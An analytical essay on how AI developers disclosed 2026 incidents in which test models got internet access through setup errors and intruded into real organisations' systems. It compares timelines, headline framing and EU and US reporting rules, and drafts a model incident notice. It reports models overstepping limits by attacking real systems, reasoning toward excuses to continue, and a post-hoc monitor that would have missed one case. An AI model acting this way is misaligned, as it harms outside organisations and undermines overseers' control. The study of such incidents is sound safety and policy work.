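| Company | When it happened | When the company found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three incidents | From April 2026 | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | August | 9 September |
| Meta | Not stated | Probably late July | 5 August |
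| Google | May 2026 | Probably late July | 18 September |

The two "probably" entries are based on Irregular's statement to Sabin that it notified the relevant companies in late July. If Google learned of the intrusions then, it waited seven or eight weeks to disclose them. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) claims in its headline that Google "kept it quiet for months". That fits the gap between May and September, but Google may not have known about the intrusions for much of that time. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) reports Google's explanation that it did not disclose the intrusions because it did not consider them an example of misalignment.

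On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing. This case is easy to confuse with the cases above, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so a setup error can't explain what it did.

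### What the companies knew and what they inferred

| Company | Known | Inferred, or from unnamed sources | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models entered outside systems in seven test runs | Why the models carried on | What in their training caused it |
| Meta | A model exploited a security flaw in another company's service | That the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and altered the company's systems | Who was affected, and how badly |
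| Google | A model entered three companies' systems | That it stopped because it realised they were real | Whether it would stop again |

Anthropic's account changed the most. In July it wrote that Claude had believed, arguably reasonably, that the real systems were part of the exercise, since it had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software and setup around a model). It withdrew this explanation on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, conceding that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

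In between, Anthropic's researchers had run experiments in which they restarted the models from various points in the test records and edited the evidence the models saw. When they made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its behaviour. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same computer output without the preceding events were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards interpretations that let them continue, and that they had pursued their task recklessly.

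The July report had also described a reassuring result, in which Anthropic's newest model stopped by itself after recognising that its target was real. The company thought this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better. But when researchers re-ran the model from points in that test, it usually carried on attacking, so the original stop may have been luck.

The September explanation is better supported, but it is still an inference. Models don't always write down everything that influences them, and Anthropic describes its evidence from the models' internal computations as weak. Anthropic is also investigating its own product, so it has signed an agreement giving METR wide access to records and staff, initially for eight weeks.

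*The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* argues that the developer has the fastest access to the evidence but also faces strong financial and political pressure to present a coherent story quickly. Anthropic blamed its early mistake on wanting to disclose the incidents promptly. Prompt disclosure was useful, because the two organisations Anthropic could reach by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. But Anthropic could have reported the events just as quickly while leaving open why the models acted as they did.

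Google's explanation resembles the one Anthropic had just withdrawn. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that in all three cases "the model stopped" and that it had acted appropriately. Google called the episode a case of "mistaken identity". Three stops out of three are only mildly reassuring, because a model that stopped half the time would stop in all three cases one time in eight. Anthropic found that a developer can learn much more by repeating the test from the same starting point.

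Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would issue a full retrospective after its investigation. It does not appear to have published one since.

### How uncertainty was lost in the headlines

In each case, how the model got onto the internet is a separate question from why it attacked the systems it found there. In the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google, setup errors gave the models internet access, but many headlines suggested that the models had freed themselves.

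Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Escaped Testing, Breaching Three Companies*, described the incident as an escape, although Anthropic had written that Claude "gained unauthorized access" but never deliberately tried to escape. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, went further and attributed to Anthropic the claim that the models "managed to escape." CBS News (2026) instead quoted the company in its headline, *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing*.

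Coverage of the other two companies followed the same pattern. The Wall Street Journal's headline, which Willison (2026) quotes, called Google's case the "First Known Breakout by Google's AI". Moon (2026) used "escaped" in the headline, *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, and mentioned the testing partner's misconfiguration in the summary below it. Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* began by adding Meta to "the list of companies with AI agents going rogue", then gave Meta's account of an inadvertent error.

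OpenAI's case probably encouraged the confusion, because its models really had exploited a previously unknown flaw to get online. A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) refers to "the successful efforts by these models to gain unauthorized internet access" in several test environments. This describes what happened at OpenAI, not what Meta had reported. The mistake appears in the letter's argument for federal testing standards and disclosure obligations.

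Details were also stated with more certainty as they were repeated. Reuters attributed the name of Meta's model, and the claim that it had altered another company's systems, to a report in The Information that relied on unnamed sources. The AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* kept the word "reportedly". The AI-written summaries in the OECD's monitor dropped the word, and the monitor produced two incompatible entries on the same day. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) stated that no damage occurred. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) presented the alteration of the systems as fact and counted it as harm to property. Anyone who counts incidents from such a database could record one event twice, once as harmless and once as harmful.

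The companies' descriptions weren't always more accurate than the headlines. "Going rogue" was an exaggeration, because Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned task or tried to hide what they did. But "operational failure" understated the models' role. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* correctly reported in September that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". A reader who stopped there would have missed Anthropic's main new finding, that the models' own behaviour was partly to blame.

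### Will it happen again?

An AI incident report comes after the harm, unlike a weather warning, which tells people what to expect beforehand. Most readers of an incident report want to know whether the same thing will happen again, and the published figures can give very different impressions depending on the reference class.

| What someone could count | Result |
|---|---|
| Intrusions among the 141,006 test runs in Anthropic's July review | 6, or one in about 23,500 |
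| Intrusions among the 481 million records in its later search | 7, or one in about 69 million |
| Severely harmful actions by Mythos 5 in a recreation of its incident | About 80% of attempts |
| The same for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | About 30% of attempts |

The most reassuring figure, one in 69 million, is also the least informative, because most of those records came from work in which a model had no opportunity to attack anyone. The July figure covers runs in which Anthropic thought internet access was possible, but the July search missed the records that contained the fourth incident. The last two rows show how models behave once a test has gone wrong in a particular way, with no legitimate solution available. Even these results may not match real life, because in the recreation the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings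 were simulated.

Another intrusion of this kind would require both a faulty test and a model that acts harmfully once it is online. Irregular says it has fixed all known issues on its side. Suppose one test in 1,000 still gives a model internet access by mistake, and the model then does harm 30% of the time. A developer that runs 10,000 such tests should expect about three intrusions, or eight if the model does harm 80% of the time. Better training helps, but in this example developers could reduce the number further by making sure the tests have no internet connection.

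Monitoring would also help, though not always. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour. But another monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the surroundings as simulated based on that reasoning.

The number of companies involved is a poor measure of how common the problem is. Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's, and it told Sabin that Google's involved the same security issues. News reports that added companies one at a time could make a single shared fault look like several independent ones.

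### Watches, scheduled updates and impact-based warnings

US forecasters issue a tornado watch for a large area where tornadoes are possible in the next few hours, and a warning for a much smaller area when radar shows a likely tornado or somebody has seen one. People under a watch should check that they can get to shelter and keep following the news, while those under a warning should take shelter immediately.

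Something like a weather watch would have been appropriate in late July 2026. Anthropic knew that Irregular's tests could leave models connected to the internet, and that other developers also used Irregular. A public watch could have prompted every developer with models in such tests to check its records, and organisations to look for unexplained activity since the spring. Irregular notified the developers privately, but this did not help organisations that had not noticed an intrusion. A watch also needs an end date, and this one could have expired once every developer had reported what it found.

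Forecasters also update the public on a schedule. The National Hurricane Center issues a full advisory on an active storm every six hours, even if the forecast hasn't changed, so people don't have to guess what silence means. In its July report, Anthropic promised an update only "if any details change". Readers who heard nothing in August couldn't tell whether Anthropic still considered its first explanation correct. Anthropic found the fourth incident that month. It cited the disclosures when it raised its alignment risk rating on 1 September, and publicly withdrew its July explanation eight days later.

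Impact-based warnings describe a hazard and its expected effects. The US National Weather Service began trying them in 2012, after the Joplin tornado. Its tornado warnings now have separate lines for the hazard, the source of the information and the expected impact. The source line distinguishes rotation seen on radar from a confirmed tornado, so readers learn how good the evidence is without interpreting a probability.

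Experiments suggest that describing impacts in a warning improves people's understanding more reliably than it changes their behaviour. In a 2018 study, Sally Potter and colleagues showed 1,364 New Zealanders a warning about a hypothetical storm. Some saw a conventional warning about the weather, and others saw one that described its effects. Those who saw the effects described found the storm more threatening, were more concerned and understood the possible effects better, but they were no more likely to say they would take protective action. The Florida State University trial of the new hurricane map had a similar result.

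Stronger descriptions can also backfire. In an American survey experiment from 2015, Joseph Ripberger and colleagues found that people were more likely to say they would protect themselves when a tornado warning described worse consequences. But with the most severe descriptions, more people said they would leave home instead of sheltering there, and leaving can be more dangerous. Participants in both studies responded to imaginary storms, so the results don't establish what people do in real ones.

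For AI incidents, the impact line would help most where reports use the words "hacked" and "breached", which can mean anything from opening a page to destroying a database. The most serious effect that Anthropic identified in July was that a model reached a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's real data. In another incident, harmful code from a model ran on 15 outside systems. According to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026), Google's model retrieved nothing. The headlines made these cases sound much the same, but a short description of the effects would let readers compare them.

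### What developers have to report

Under Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, must report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. Providers generally have 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but only ten days for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure. They may send an incomplete report and complete it later.

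Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Companies that sign it also agree to send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. Of these rules, the update requirement is the closest to a forecaster's schedule, but the updates go to regulators, not the public.

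California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. To qualify, an incident must usually involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The intrusions described here would probably not have qualified. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline but does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

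None of the three laws requires a developer to state how confident it is in its explanation. California's law requires the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. Article 73 comes closer, because the duty to report begins once a provider has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". But it does not define what probability counts as reasonable, and a provider that reports a suspected cause does not have to say how likely that cause is.

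More detailed reporting forms would not settle this either. AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents* (2026) notes that the OECD's common reporting framework has 29 criteria but does not cover how to establish the facts. It says that Article 73 and its draft guidance likewise specify what to report and when, but not how to investigate. METR has called for independent investigations into the causes of AI agents' misbehaviour. The Decoder reports that METR's review in May documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Calling these acts deliberate requires the same sort of inference that Anthropic had to revise.

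AI incidents have no agreed severity scale. The OECD's monitor distinguishes incidents, which have led to harm, from hazards, which plausibly could, so close calls would usually be hazards. In its September report, Anthropic rated how worrying each model's behaviour was using colours from green to red, and described the ratings as subjective. A public scale would need separate ratings for the harm done and for what the event revealed about the safeguards. Nuclear agencies already consider both on their seven-level event scale, so a plant can be rated for a serious safety system failure even if no radiation escapes. The Mythos 5 incident would score much higher for failed safeguards than for harm done.

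### A model incident notice

The notice below shows how Anthropic could have announced its three incidents on 30 July 2026. It uses only what the company knew at the time, apart from the probability and the update schedule, which are invented.

| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| What happened | Because of a setup error, AI models in our security tests had access to the internet and entered the systems of three real organisations. The earliest case was in April. |
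| How sure we are | We are certain that the models entered these systems. We do not know why they continued. They often wrote that the systems were simulated, but this may not be the real reason. We think there is a 20–40% chance that we have missed another case. |
| Who is affected | Three organisations. We have reached two and are trying to reach the third. One model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data, and harmful code from another ran on 15 outside systems. The tests had no access to our customers' data. |
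| What to do | If you use Claude, you do not need to do anything. If you test AI models, check for yourself that your test systems have no internet connection, and search your records for signs that a model got online. |
| When we will update | On 13 August, and every two weeks after that until an outside investigator has reported, even if we have nothing new. We have stopped these tests and will announce any decision to restart them. |

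The notice puts the setup error and the intrusion in the same sentence because many people will see only that sentence. A journalist could still write "escaped", but that would contradict the notice. Like the source line in a tornado warning, the second field separates what the company observed from what it suspects. In September, Anthropic would then have answered an open question instead of withdrawing a claim. When a fourth incident was discovered in August, readers would also have already known that this was possible.

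The last field covers recurrence as far as Anthropic could in July. Because the tests had stopped, the same accident could not happen again at Anthropic for the time being, and the company had not yet measured how its models would behave if it did. By September it could have added the 80% and 30% figures, with a sentence explaining that they apply only to a faulty test that gives the model no legitimate way to finish its task.

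Researchers could test the notice by giving it to some journalists and Anthropic's original report to others, then asking each to write a headline and two sentences. They could count how many wrote that the models had escaped, and how many stated a reason for the models' behaviour as fact. They could also show only the headlines to a separate group of readers and ask whether they thought their own data was at risk.
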